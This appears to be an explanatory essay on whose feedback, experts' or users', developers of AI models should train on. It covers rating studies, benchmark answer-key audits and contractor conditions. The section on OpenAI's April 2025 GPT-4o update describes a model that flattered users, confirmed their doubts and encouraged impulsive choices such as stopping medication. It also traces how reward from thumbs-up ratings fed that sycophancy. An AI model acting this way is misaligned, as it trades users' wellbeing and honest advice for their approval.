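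### Trained writers and general readers

Literary prose is a good test of how far experts and users differ, because a reader can dislike a passage that has no factual mistakes. For *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books*, Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon (2025) recruited 28 writers from leading American creative-writing programmes and 516 general readers with college degrees. The writers and three language models wrote passages of up to 450 words in the style of 50 prize-winning authors, including Han Kang and Salman Rushdie. They all worked from the same instructions, which contained 20 sample excerpts and a description of the author's style.

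Both groups of readers then chose between a human passage and an AI passage without knowing which was which. In some comparisons, they picked the better-written passage. In others, they also saw the author's original passage and picked whichever of the two was closer to its style. For a second round, the researchers fine-tuned (further trained) a separate GPT-4o model for each of 30 living authors on that author's complete works.

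The paper reports its results as odds ratios, which divide the odds of choosing the AI passage by the odds of choosing the human one. When there are only two options, each of these odds is the inverse of the other, so the ratio is the ordinary odds squared. The share of choices that went to the AI passage is therefore:

share = √(odds ratio)/(1 + √(odds ratio))

The odds ratio for the trained writers' first verdict on quality was 0.13, which works out to about 73% for human text and 27% against. That is less than three to one, although the paper describes the writers' early verdicts as a six- to eight-fold preference for human text.

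| Share of choices for the AI passage | Trained writers: style | Trained writers: quality | General readers: style | General readers: quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 29% | 27% | 51% | 57% |
| After fine-tuning | 74% | 58% | 80% | 70% |

Before fine-tuning, a developer who wanted better prose would have pushed the model in opposite directions depending on whether they asked the trained writers or general readers. The writers tended to reject passages that an AI-detection program recognised as machine-written, and clichés accounted for about 16% of that tendency. General readers did not mind such passages. Both groups could be right, since a phrase that a writer has seen many times may still seem fresh to someone who reads less.

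The general readers also hardly agreed with one another about quality before fine-tuning (kappa 0.08), while the trained writers agreed moderately (0.41). This would be a good reason to trust the writers' labels more on a factual question, but this was a question of taste, and Chakrabarty and colleagues had expected general readers to differ. Inattentive readers would also produce a low kappa. Either way, the 57% majority for AI prose poorly describes what any particular reader likes.

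After fine-tuning, both groups preferred the AI passages, general readers by a wider margin. The model improved because it was trained on the authors' books, not on either group's choices. The groups' earlier disagreement was therefore partly about the particular passages they were shown, and training on better examples reduced it without anyone having to choose between the groups' tastes. The study does not show what a model would write if it were trained on one group's choices.

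Two features of the design may have affected the results. The trained readers had also written the human passages, and although they never judged their own, they may have favoured the kind of writing their programmes teach. The fine-tuned models learned from each author's complete works, while the writers' instructions contained only 20 excerpts. The second round covered fewer authors and only one of the three models, so the size of the shift is approximate.

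The results still give developers some guidance on whose feedback to use. Literary training is a reason to give someone's label more weight when judging whether a passage sounds like Han Kang, because that is partly a factual question that readers can check against her writing. Whether a passage is well written depends more on who will read it, so a tool for literary publishers should probably learn from trained writers, and an app for bedtime stories from parents and children.

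### Oncologists and patients judging the same replies

In medicine, experts and users can disagree even about qualities with the same name. For *Application of AI Chatbot in Responding to Asynchronous Text-Based Messages From Patients*, Bai, Wang and colleagues (2025) collected 4,257 written consultations between cancer patients and 17 Chinese oncologists, and had GPT-4 answer the same messages. Three other oncologists and 20 cancer patients then judged both sets of replies, which the researchers presented in random order after removing GPT-4's standard disclaimers. The table gives the share of replies whose empathy the judges rated "great" or "excellent".

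| Purpose of the consultation | Judges | Physicians' replies | GPT-4's replies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explaining symptoms or test results | Oncologists | 6% | 76% |
| Explaining symptoms or test results | Patients | 62% | 57% |
| Deciding on treatment | Oncologists | 30% | 47% |
| Deciding on treatment | Patients | 70% | 17% |

An oncologist who rates a reply's empathy is estimating how it would affect someone else, and these oncologists estimated poorly. If a developer had used their empathy ratings to train a model to answer treatment questions, the training would have rewarded the replies that patients found colder.

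The two panels also differed on whether replies about treatment were complete. The oncologists rated about 97% of both the physicians' and GPT-4's replies fully complete. The patients rated 88% of the physicians' replies at least moderately complete, but only 65% of GPT-4's. The oncologists had looked for missing clinical information, while the patients had checked whether the reply dealt with all the questions. A reply could therefore satisfy the oncologists and still leave out something the patient had asked, such as whether she can keep working.

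Only the oncologists rated accuracy. They found errors in 3.1% of GPT-4's replies about treatment and 2.0% of the physicians', a small difference that patients would probably not have noticed.

The patients had not sent the messages themselves, and each volunteered to judge more than 400 consultations, so some may have tired. Their preference for physicians' empathy is also unusual. *Impact of Large Language Model–Based AI Tools on Physician-Patient Communication*, a systematic review, found that AI replies equalled or surpassed physicians' on empathy in all but one study, whether the judges were patients, clinicians or other people. The cancer study is therefore good evidence that a few oncologists cannot stand in for patients, but weak evidence about which replies patients generally prefer.

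Afolabi, Afolabi and colleagues (2026), in *Faithful or Just Plausible?*, had five physicians and ten lay people rate three models' answers to 30 health questions from an online forum. The physicians rated ChatGPT's answers the most accurate and complete, while the lay readers liked all three models about equally. Lay readers tended to find ChatGPT's answers harder to understand when the physicians considered them more accurate and complete. The sample is small, and Gemini's results were more encouraging, since lay readers tended to trust its more accurate answers more. But a developer who relied only on physicians' ratings of completeness could end up with explanations that patients cannot follow.

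### The ChatGPT update that users liked

Relying on users can go wrong too. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, one of the models in ChatGPT, and began withdrawing it three days after completing the release. The updated model was sycophantic, or too agreeable. It flattered people, confirmed their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that its reinforcement learning combines several reward signals, including ones for correctness, safety and popularity with users. The update that made ChatGPT more sycophantic added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons. This and other changes had each looked beneficial alone, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had kept sycophancy in check.

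Suppose a man writes that he feels better and has decided to stop taking his medication. An honest answer scores 0.8 on the main signal and 0.5 on user ratings, while a flattering answer scores 0.5 and 0.9. If user ratings make up 30% of the total, the honest answer scores higher overall, 0.71 to 0.62. If they make up 50%, the flattering answer scores higher, 0.70 to 0.65. OpenAI has not published the weights it used.

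Before the release, OpenAI's automated tests looked good and the small number of users who tried the new model seemed to like it, but some of the company's expert testers reported that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. These testers were experienced model designers who knew the Model Spec, OpenAI's written principles for how models should behave. They were therefore experts in the developer's own standard, and in Coyne's terms their role was to extend the designers' judgement.

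The testers did not explicitly report sycophancy and were more worried about tone and style. None of the tests required for release measured sycophancy, so OpenAI had to weigh the testers' vague unease against favourable results from users. It released the model because of the users' response and later called this the wrong decision. The company has since promised to block a release over problems with a model's behaviour even when user tests look good.

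This account comes from OpenAI, which calls its explanation an early assessment. OpenAI did not publish the results of the user tests or train a comparable model without the new signal, so it is unclear how much of the sycophancy came from user ratings. If testers feel uneasy about half of the updates that turn out well, a rule that their doubts always prevent a release would block those updates too, which is easy to overlook when judging this case in hindsight. OpenAI could check how often testers doubt good updates by recording their doubts before each release and comparing them with what happened afterwards.

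Users also helped reveal the problem. OpenAI lists their feedback among the signals that made the failure clear within two days of the full release. A thumbs-up rates one answer, but someone who has used a model for a weekend can complain that it agrees with everything.

### Approval now and benefit later

In its first account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI blamed too much attention to short-term feedback. The man who stopped his medication may press thumbs-up tonight and regret it in a month when his symptoms return, but nobody will ask him then to change his rating. Both opinions are his, so giving more weight to the later one would not replace his goal with a physician's.

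OpenAI planned to give users' long-term satisfaction much more weight. This should help with regrets of that kind, but people can be satisfied for years with advice that harmed them. If an explanation of atrial fibrillation leaves out the risk of stroke, the patient may never find out, and so never lower her rating. Someone who depends emotionally on a chatbot may also be very satisfied and use it every day, which a developer could mistake for a benefit.

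Developers can better capture a user's later interest by measuring what an answer achieved. A week after the explanation, they could ask the patient what atrial fibrillation is and which symptoms need urgent help. A cardiologist would have to write the correct answers, but the test result would depend on whether the patient had understood.

Domain experts' immediate approval can also be misleading. *Preferred, Not Safer* (2026) analyses 26,804 blind comparisons from a platform where more than 700 clinicians also rated answers on separate aspects of clinical quality. It concludes that the clinicians' preferences are a poor guide to which answers are safe. In *MedArena* (2026), clinicians asked models their own medical questions and chose between two answers. They cited depth, detail and clarity more often than factual accuracy as reasons for their choices, perhaps because both answers were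 usually accurate. A developer who only asks a physician which answer she prefers may therefore learn little about safety, and should also ask whether either answer could hurt a patient.

### Who should decide which question

The best argument for relying on users is that they know their purpose and have to live with the result. The patient may want a plain explanation so that she can tell her children about her condition, and a cardiologist reading the request could not know this. Domain experts can badly misjudge what users need, as the oncologists did with empathy.

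Domain expertise also cannot settle some questions. Chua and colleagues cite a 2024 survey of young Malaysians in which 49% supported keeping the special privileges of the Bumiputera, a category that includes Malays and indigenous groups, while 48% wanted equal treatment regardless of race and religion. A constitutional lawyer can explain the law, but has no better claim than other citizens to decide which view a chatbot should favour.

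Domain experts have the stronger case when a user cannot see the harm. A patient who doesn't know about a risk cannot ask to be warned about it, even though she has to live with the result. *Mapping applications and evaluations of LLM-enabled AI chatbots for health purposes*, a review of health chatbots, reports that higher ratings for empathy sometimes coincided with less agreement with scientific consensus and more potential for harm. The person who rates an answer is also not always the one it affects. A parent might like a wrong answer about a child's dose of paracetamol, and the child could then be given the wrong dose.

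Coyne recommends collecting separate feedback on each quality from people qualified to judge it, but he leaves open how to combine the results when they conflict. Averaging them would bring back the problem of the warfarin rubric, in which good points made up for dangerous advice. It would be safer to have cardiologists reject explanations with serious errors or omissions, and let patients choose among the rest. Patients will also differ in how much detail and warmth they want, so a developer can offer several styles instead of training the model towards an average.

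This arrangement gives the cardiologists a lot of power, because they decide which omissions are serious. If they reject every explanation that leaves something out, they will reject every plain one. The developer could ask them to name a decision that the missing information might change. A patient who isn't told about the risk of stroke might not see why she should take a blood thinner, but she would probably do everything the same without knowing the names of the heart's chambers.

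## Effort, pay and checking: why expert-written data still contains errors

A cardiologist who has forty explanations to check before lunch may miss a dangerous omission that she would have caught with more time. How many errors she finds depends on her knowledge of the heart, her time, her pay and the chance that someone will check her work.

Developers rarely publish the training data they buy from specialists, so outsiders can't count the errors in it. The best available evidence comes from audits of four public test sets that skilled people wrote or screened.

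### Four audits

SWE-bench Verified contains 500 programming problems, each taken from a bug report for an open-source Python project. A model has to write a fix that passes hidden tests. The project's own developers wrote those tests to check their own fix, not to grade anyone else's. OpenAI published the set in 2024 after software engineers had reviewed 1,699 problems from an older collection and removed the unfair ones. Three engineers checked each problem independently.

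OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes a second review of 138 of the 500 problems, chosen because OpenAI's model o3 had not solved them consistently in 64 runs. At least six engineers reviewed each problem, and another team confirmed any flaw they reported. They found serious flaws in 82 of the problems (59.4%). In 49 of these, the tests required details that the description didn't mention. One test expected a function named "get_annotation", so a correct fix that used another name failed. In 26 others, the tests checked for extra functionality. For example, one description covered a single fault, but the tests covered three.

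The 59.4% applies only to problems that were difficult for a model. The 82 flawed problems are 16.4% of all 500, and the true share is higher if any of the other 362 are flawed. Three engineers had approved each of the 82. They knew how to program, but a reviewer can catch an overly strict test only by imagining correct solutions other than the official one. That takes time and is easy to skip when the official fix looks reasonable.

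OpenAI then recommended SWE-Bench Pro, which Scale AI had released. Center for AI Safety's *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro* describes it as a harder set with 731 public tasks in four programming languages. A program had collected the tasks from the histories of software projects, so their tests also came from developers checking their own changes. OpenAI later audited the set in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*. An automated filter flagged 286 of the 731 tasks. A researcher working with AI agents judged 200 of these broken, or 27% of the whole set. A review of each flagged task by five engineers found 249 broken, or 34% of the set. OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the tasks were broken and withdrew its recommendation.

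The engineers reviewed only flagged tasks, so the estimate leaves out any flaws that the filter missed. Giving the engineers some unflagged tasks too would have revealed missed flaws and shown how readily they call a task broken when they expect to find faults.

Models also pass some broken tasks. The best models passed 80.3% of SWE-Bench Pro, so if 30% of the tasks are broken, these models must have passed at least a third of the broken ones. Some tests are so lenient that an incomplete fix passes. This was the engineers' most common complaint for 9.4% of the benchmark's tasks.

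FrontierMath is a set of difficult problems that mathematicians wrote and vetted for the research organisation Epoch AI. A typical problem takes a researcher in the relevant branch of mathematics several hours to solve. In May 2026, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* announced that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* reports that, after a human review, 135 problems were corrected and 12 were removed, together 42% of the original 350.

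Epoch AI reviewed the whole set, so this figure doesn't depend on how anyone chose a sample. *The Epoch Brief* (2026) calls the errors "small but critical". A mathematician can have the right idea but make one slip near the end that leaves the official answer wrong. Models scored higher on the corrected version, and their ranking stayed similar. Claude Fable 5, an Anthropic model, reached 87% on the main set and 88% on the hardest problems. If a third of the answers had still been wrong, a model that never matches a wrong answer could not have exceeded about 67%, so the corrections seem to have removed most of the errors.

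Phan, Gatti and colleagues, who made *Humanity's Last Exam*, accept that it contains errors but dispute how many. Their 2025 paper of the same name describes two rounds of review by people with graduate degrees. Reviewers did not have to verify a solution if that would take more than five minutes, and their instructions put the average review at three to five minutes. A reviewer could therefore follow the instructions and still approve a wrong answer to a research-level question.

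FutureHouse, an organisation that builds AI tools for searching scientific literature, audited the 321 chemistry and biology questions in Humanity's Last Exam that had no images. Ríos (2025), in *About accuracy in Humanity's Last Exam*, reports that the audit used one of these tools and independent experts. Published research directly contradicted about 30% of the official answers and supported about 50%, while the rest depended on interpretation. The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong* notes that FutureHouse also released a smaller set of questions it had vetted.

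In reply, Phan and colleagues had several experts review questions in biology, chemistry and health, and let the original authors respond to objections. Experts still disagreed with about 18% of the official answers. The figure rose to 25% when a single objection was enough to count an answer as disputed, a rule they consider close to FutureHouse's. They estimate a figure of 15.4% for the whole public set, based on a sample of 300 questions.

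Much of the gap between 29% and 18% therefore seems to come from the rule for counting an error. A lone reviewer may not know of a decades-old paper that supports an answer, as happened in several cases. But question writers have reasons to defend their questions, since everyone with an accepted question could become a co-author of the paper, and the best 550 questions earned prizes of $500 or $5,000. Even by the makers' own estimate, about one question in six or seven is in dispute.

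| Test set | Who wrote and screened it | What the audit covered | Result | Who stands behind the result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | Open-source developers wrote the tests; three engineers screened each problem | 138 of 500, all difficult for o3 | 59.4% flawed | OpenAI, about a set it had curated |
| SWE-Bench Pro | Developers wrote the tests; a program collected the tasks | 286 of 731, flagged by a filter | About 30% of all tasks broken | OpenAI, about Scale AI's set; its two reviews gave 27% and 34% |
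| FrontierMath | Mathematicians wrote and vetted the problems | All 350 | Errors addressed in 42% | Epoch AI, about its own set |
| *Humanity's Last Exam* | Mostly academics wrote it; reviewers had graduate degrees | 321 chemistry and biology questions | About 29% contradicted by research | FutureHouse; the makers estimate 18% for a similar group of subjects |

### How choosing hard questions collects errors

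The people who assembled these sets wanted problems that models could not solve, and selecting for such problems raises the error rate even when everyone works carefully. Suppose specialists write 1,000 questions, 50 of which have a wrong answer key. Models answer 80% of the other 950 correctly and never match a wrong key. If the organisers keep only the questions that the models fail, they keep 190 questions with correct keys and all 50 with wrong ones, so the error rate rises from 5% to 21%.

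In general, if e is the original share of wrong keys and a is the models' accuracy on sound questions, then:

error rate after filtering = e/(e + (1 - e) × (1 - a))

| Models' accuracy on sound questions | Sound questions kept | Wrong keys kept | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 950 | 50 | 5% |
| 50% | 475 | 50 | 10% |
| 80% | 190 | 50 | 21% |
| 90% | 95 | 50 | 34% |
| 98% | 19 | 50 | 72% |

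The problem grows as models improve. If a developer keeps asking the same specialists for questions its latest model can't answer, a larger share of those questions will contain errors each year unless the developer also checks them better.

*Humanity's Last Exam* shows how a small share of mistakes among submitted questions can become a much larger share after filtering. If 15.4% of the roughly 13,000 questions that passed the model filter had disputed answers, that would be about 2,000 questions, or 3% of the 70,000 attempts to write one. This is a rough estimate, since contributors could submit several versions of one question and reviewers presumably removed some faulty ones later. The filter can also mislead contributors, because someone who has made an honest mistake sees every model give a different answer and may conclude that the question is excellent.

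Models sometimes match a wrong answer key. They may make the same natural mistake as the key's author, or they may have seen the official answer during training. OpenAI found that GPT-5.2 had solved 31 SWE-bench Verified tasks that the company considered almost impossible. One task required a parameter that its description did not ask for. The model's written reasoning mentioned the software version that introduced the parameter, so the model seems to have recalled the release notes.

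If models match 10 of the 50 wrong keys in the example, the filter removes those 10 questions, and 17% of the remaining questions have wrong keys. The filter therefore misses the errors that only authors make.

A wrong answer key in a test lowers every good model's score by about the same amount, which is why the ranking on FrontierMath hardly changed. Training on a wrong key can do more damage. In the method that compares several answers to the same question, a wrong key has no effect if all the model's answers are correct, because they all score zero. But if one of sixteen answers repeats the author's mistake, only that answer is rewarded, and training favours it over the fifteen correct ones.

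### What contractors report

A capable person might do poor work because they have too little time or don't know the subject. In September 2025, raters who judge Google's AI answers for the contractor GlobalLogic told the Guardian that the time for a task had shrunk from 30 minutes to 15 or less. In that time they had to read, check and rate answers often around 500 words long. One said she had to enter information about chemotherapy for bladder cancer, a subject she knew nothing about.

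Some contractors also know little about the purpose of the work. Another GlobalLogic rater had expected a writing job and found out only when she started that she would be rating and moderating AI output. Data companies often give projects code names and keep the client's identity secret. This protects the client's plans, but it also withholds information that contractors need to make good judgements. A physician can't decide how much detail an answer should contain if she doesn't know whether patients or medical students will read it.

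Projects can end without notice. In November 2025, according to press reports, Mercor closed a project with about 5,000 contractors and offered many of them similar work at $16 an hour instead of $21. These were general raters, but specialists on short contracts face the same uncertainty. When contractors leave, they take with them knowledge of the labelling instructions that may have taken weeks to learn. Those who expect to be dismissed also have little reason to report that the instructions are unclear.

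Hiring at this scale also makes it difficult to know who does the work. Mercor screens applicants with AI-run interviews. These can test subject knowledge, though an applicant might get help from a chatbot, and they are a poor test of how carefully someone will work months later. In 2025, Business Insider found Facebook groups offering verified accounts on data-labelling platforms for sale, so someone who knows no chemistry could buy a chemist's account and receive tasks meant for a chemist.

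Inc. magazine, drawing on internal documents, reported in June 2025 that a Scale AI programme meant to supply Google with experts' work had struggled with "spam" in 2023 and 2024, including text that contributors had generated with ChatGPT. Scale AI called the report inaccurate and said that it had safeguards to remove such material before delivery.

AI-written answers are a particular problem for a developer that pays for human knowledge. If a specialist copies a chatbot's solution, the developer may be paying specialist rates for its own model's errors. Using a model to check grammar does not raise the same problem, and a physician who uses one to find a reference may produce a better answer than she would alone. A detector that only estimates whether a text is machine-written cannot distinguish between these uses.

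### What researchers have measured

This evidence is all testimony or leaked documentation, and people with complaints are more likely to talk to reporters. Google told the Guardian that ratings are one of many signals and do not directly affect its models. The accounts show that some contractors worked under these conditions, but not how many errors resulted. To measure that, a company would have to give some randomly chosen specialists 15 minutes and others 30 for the same tasks, then compare their accuracy.

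In *Prevalence and prevention of large language model use in crowd work*, Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2023) estimated that about 30% of crowdworkers used a language model to summarise a text when nobody had told them not to. Asking them not to and blocking copy and paste cut this by about half. The summaries written with a language model were of high quality but resembled one another. When the researchers asked workers not to use one, the summaries contained fewer of the key terms. Specialists may behave differently, because they have more knowledge of their own to use but also more to gain per hour from a shortcut.

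Higher pay may not make people work more carefully either. Mason and Watts (2009), in *Financial Incentives and the "Performance of Crowds"*, found that Mechanical Turk workers did more tasks when paid more, but not more accurately. The tasks were simple, such as putting traffic photographs in order. Developers pay specialists more mainly to attract people who know the subject, which is separate from how carefully they work once hired.

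The method of payment may matter as much as the amount. Suppose a specialist earns $40 per task. She makes $80 an hour if she works carefully and takes 30 minutes per task, or $240 an hour if she hurries and takes ten. If the company refuses to pay for hurried work that it catches, it has to catch more than two thirds of it before careful work earns her more. Hourly pay removes the incentive to hurry but rewards people for working slowly, which tempts companies to set the time limits that the raters complained about.

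### People with a stake in the result

End users have another reason to be careful, since they will use the model they train. The designer who labels a hand badly in Crayons gets a program that loses track of the hand. Nobody needs to inspect her work, and she has no reason to have a chatbot do it for her.

People may also give more feedback when they know it helps others. Amershi and colleagues describe a study by Rashid and colleagues (2006) of MovieLens, a website that recommends films based on its members' ratings. Members who could see how much their ratings would help the whole community rated more films than members without this information. Members who could see the value to a group with similar tastes rated even more.

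The result concerns the number of ratings, so it doesn't show that people rated more carefully. MovieLens members were also volunteers who liked films. But explaining the value of a contribution takes little effort, though a company can't do it if the project's purpose is secret. A data company that can't name its client could still tell a physician that her corrections had removed a dangerous error from a model's answers. It could test whether this helps by telling only half of its physicians and comparing the two groups' accuracy.

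Even users with a personal stake in a model stop correcting it once it is good enough for them, and few will spend an evening correcting a chatbot that millions of strangers use. For feedback on that scale, developers depend on paid contributors, and therefore on checking their work.

### Test items with known answers

The cheapest check is to hide questions with known answers among the ordinary ones, as Scale AI did for Ziegler and colleagues. This works well against people who click at random but is less reliable for telling a fairly good rater from a careful one. If a company requires at least eight correct answers out of ten, a careful specialist who is right 90% of the time will pass 93% of the time, but a careless one who is right 60% of the time will still pass 17% of the time. Using more hidden questions reduces both kinds of mistake, but each one takes paid time that produces no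 new data.

The answer keys also have to be correct. If two of ten keys are wrong, a specialist who makes no mistakes scores eight, and her first real mistake gets her dismissed. Given the audit results, this risk is plausible for difficult questions. A company can reduce it by reading the explanations of people who fail an item, and by withdrawing an item when several otherwise reliable specialists give the same "wrong" answer.

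Test items also have to resemble the real work, because easier items only measure how carefully contractors answer easy questions. If items are repeated, contractors may recognise them or share them. Test items are unsuitable where experts disagree in principle, as the psychiatrists did.

### Second review and adjudication

A second specialist can check an answer by reading it or by solving the problem independently. Reading is faster but catches fewer errors. In the earlier example, 50 of the 240 questions that got past the models have wrong keys. If a reviewer reads each solution for five minutes and notices 40% of the wrong ones, she removes 20, leaving 30 errors in 220 questions, or 14%. A fluent solution may also persuade her, for the same reason that confident answers persuade raters.

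Suppose instead that she solves every question without seeing the key, gets 80% of the sound ones right and never makes the author's mistake. Her answers will then match the key on 152 questions, all of them sound. They will differ from it on the other 88, of which 38 are also sound. If the company throws out all 88, it loses the sound questions that were hardest for a person, which may be the ones it most wanted.

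Those 88 questions need adjudication. For *Humanity's Last Exam*, the organisers sent objections back to the people who wrote the questions. A question's writer knows it best but has the most to lose, so an independent third specialist should make the final decision. OpenAI's engineers on SWE-Bench Pro formed their own opinion of a task before they read the automated analysis, which made it harder for one mistaken argument to influence all five of them. They sent disagreements and uncertain cases for further review.

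Checking can also fail because the reviewer has the wrong kind of knowledge. The original SWE-bench Verified reviewers were software engineers, but the main flaw was that task descriptions didn't match their tests. Someone experienced in writing fair tests might have noticed more of these mismatches than a better programmer. OpenAI trained its later reviewers on the known types of flaw before they began.

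### Who can check a specialist?

A company can find thousands of people to give a second opinion on a general rater's work, but perhaps only a few dozen for a question in a narrow branch of number theory, and most of them have other jobs. For a benchmark such as FrontierMath, finding the right mathematician for each problem is harder than paying for the work. If a problem takes five hours on average, solving all 350 again would take 1,750 hours, or about $149,000 at Mercor's average rate. OpenAI funded the benchmark and, as Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* explains, commissioned and owns 300 of its questions.

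Some answers are hard to check even for people in the same field. Phan and colleagues accepted questions based on contributors' own experiments, including unpublished research, so that models could not look up the answers, but outside reviewers cannot look them up either. If the only evidence is in the contributor's laboratory notes, a second specialist can judge whether the answer is plausible but not whether it is true.

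AI tools have reduced the work of searching for errors. In the audits of SWE-Bench Pro and FrontierMath, software flagged suspicious items and people then examined them, so specialists could spend hours on a doubtful problem instead of minutes on every problem. The tools find errors mainly when their answer differs from the official one, and they will miss an error if the model makes the same mistake as the problem's author. To estimate how many such errors remain, a developer could have specialists solve a random sample of the unflagged problems from scratch. If they find 3 errors in 100 problems, the developer should expect about 30 in every 1,000 unflagged problems.
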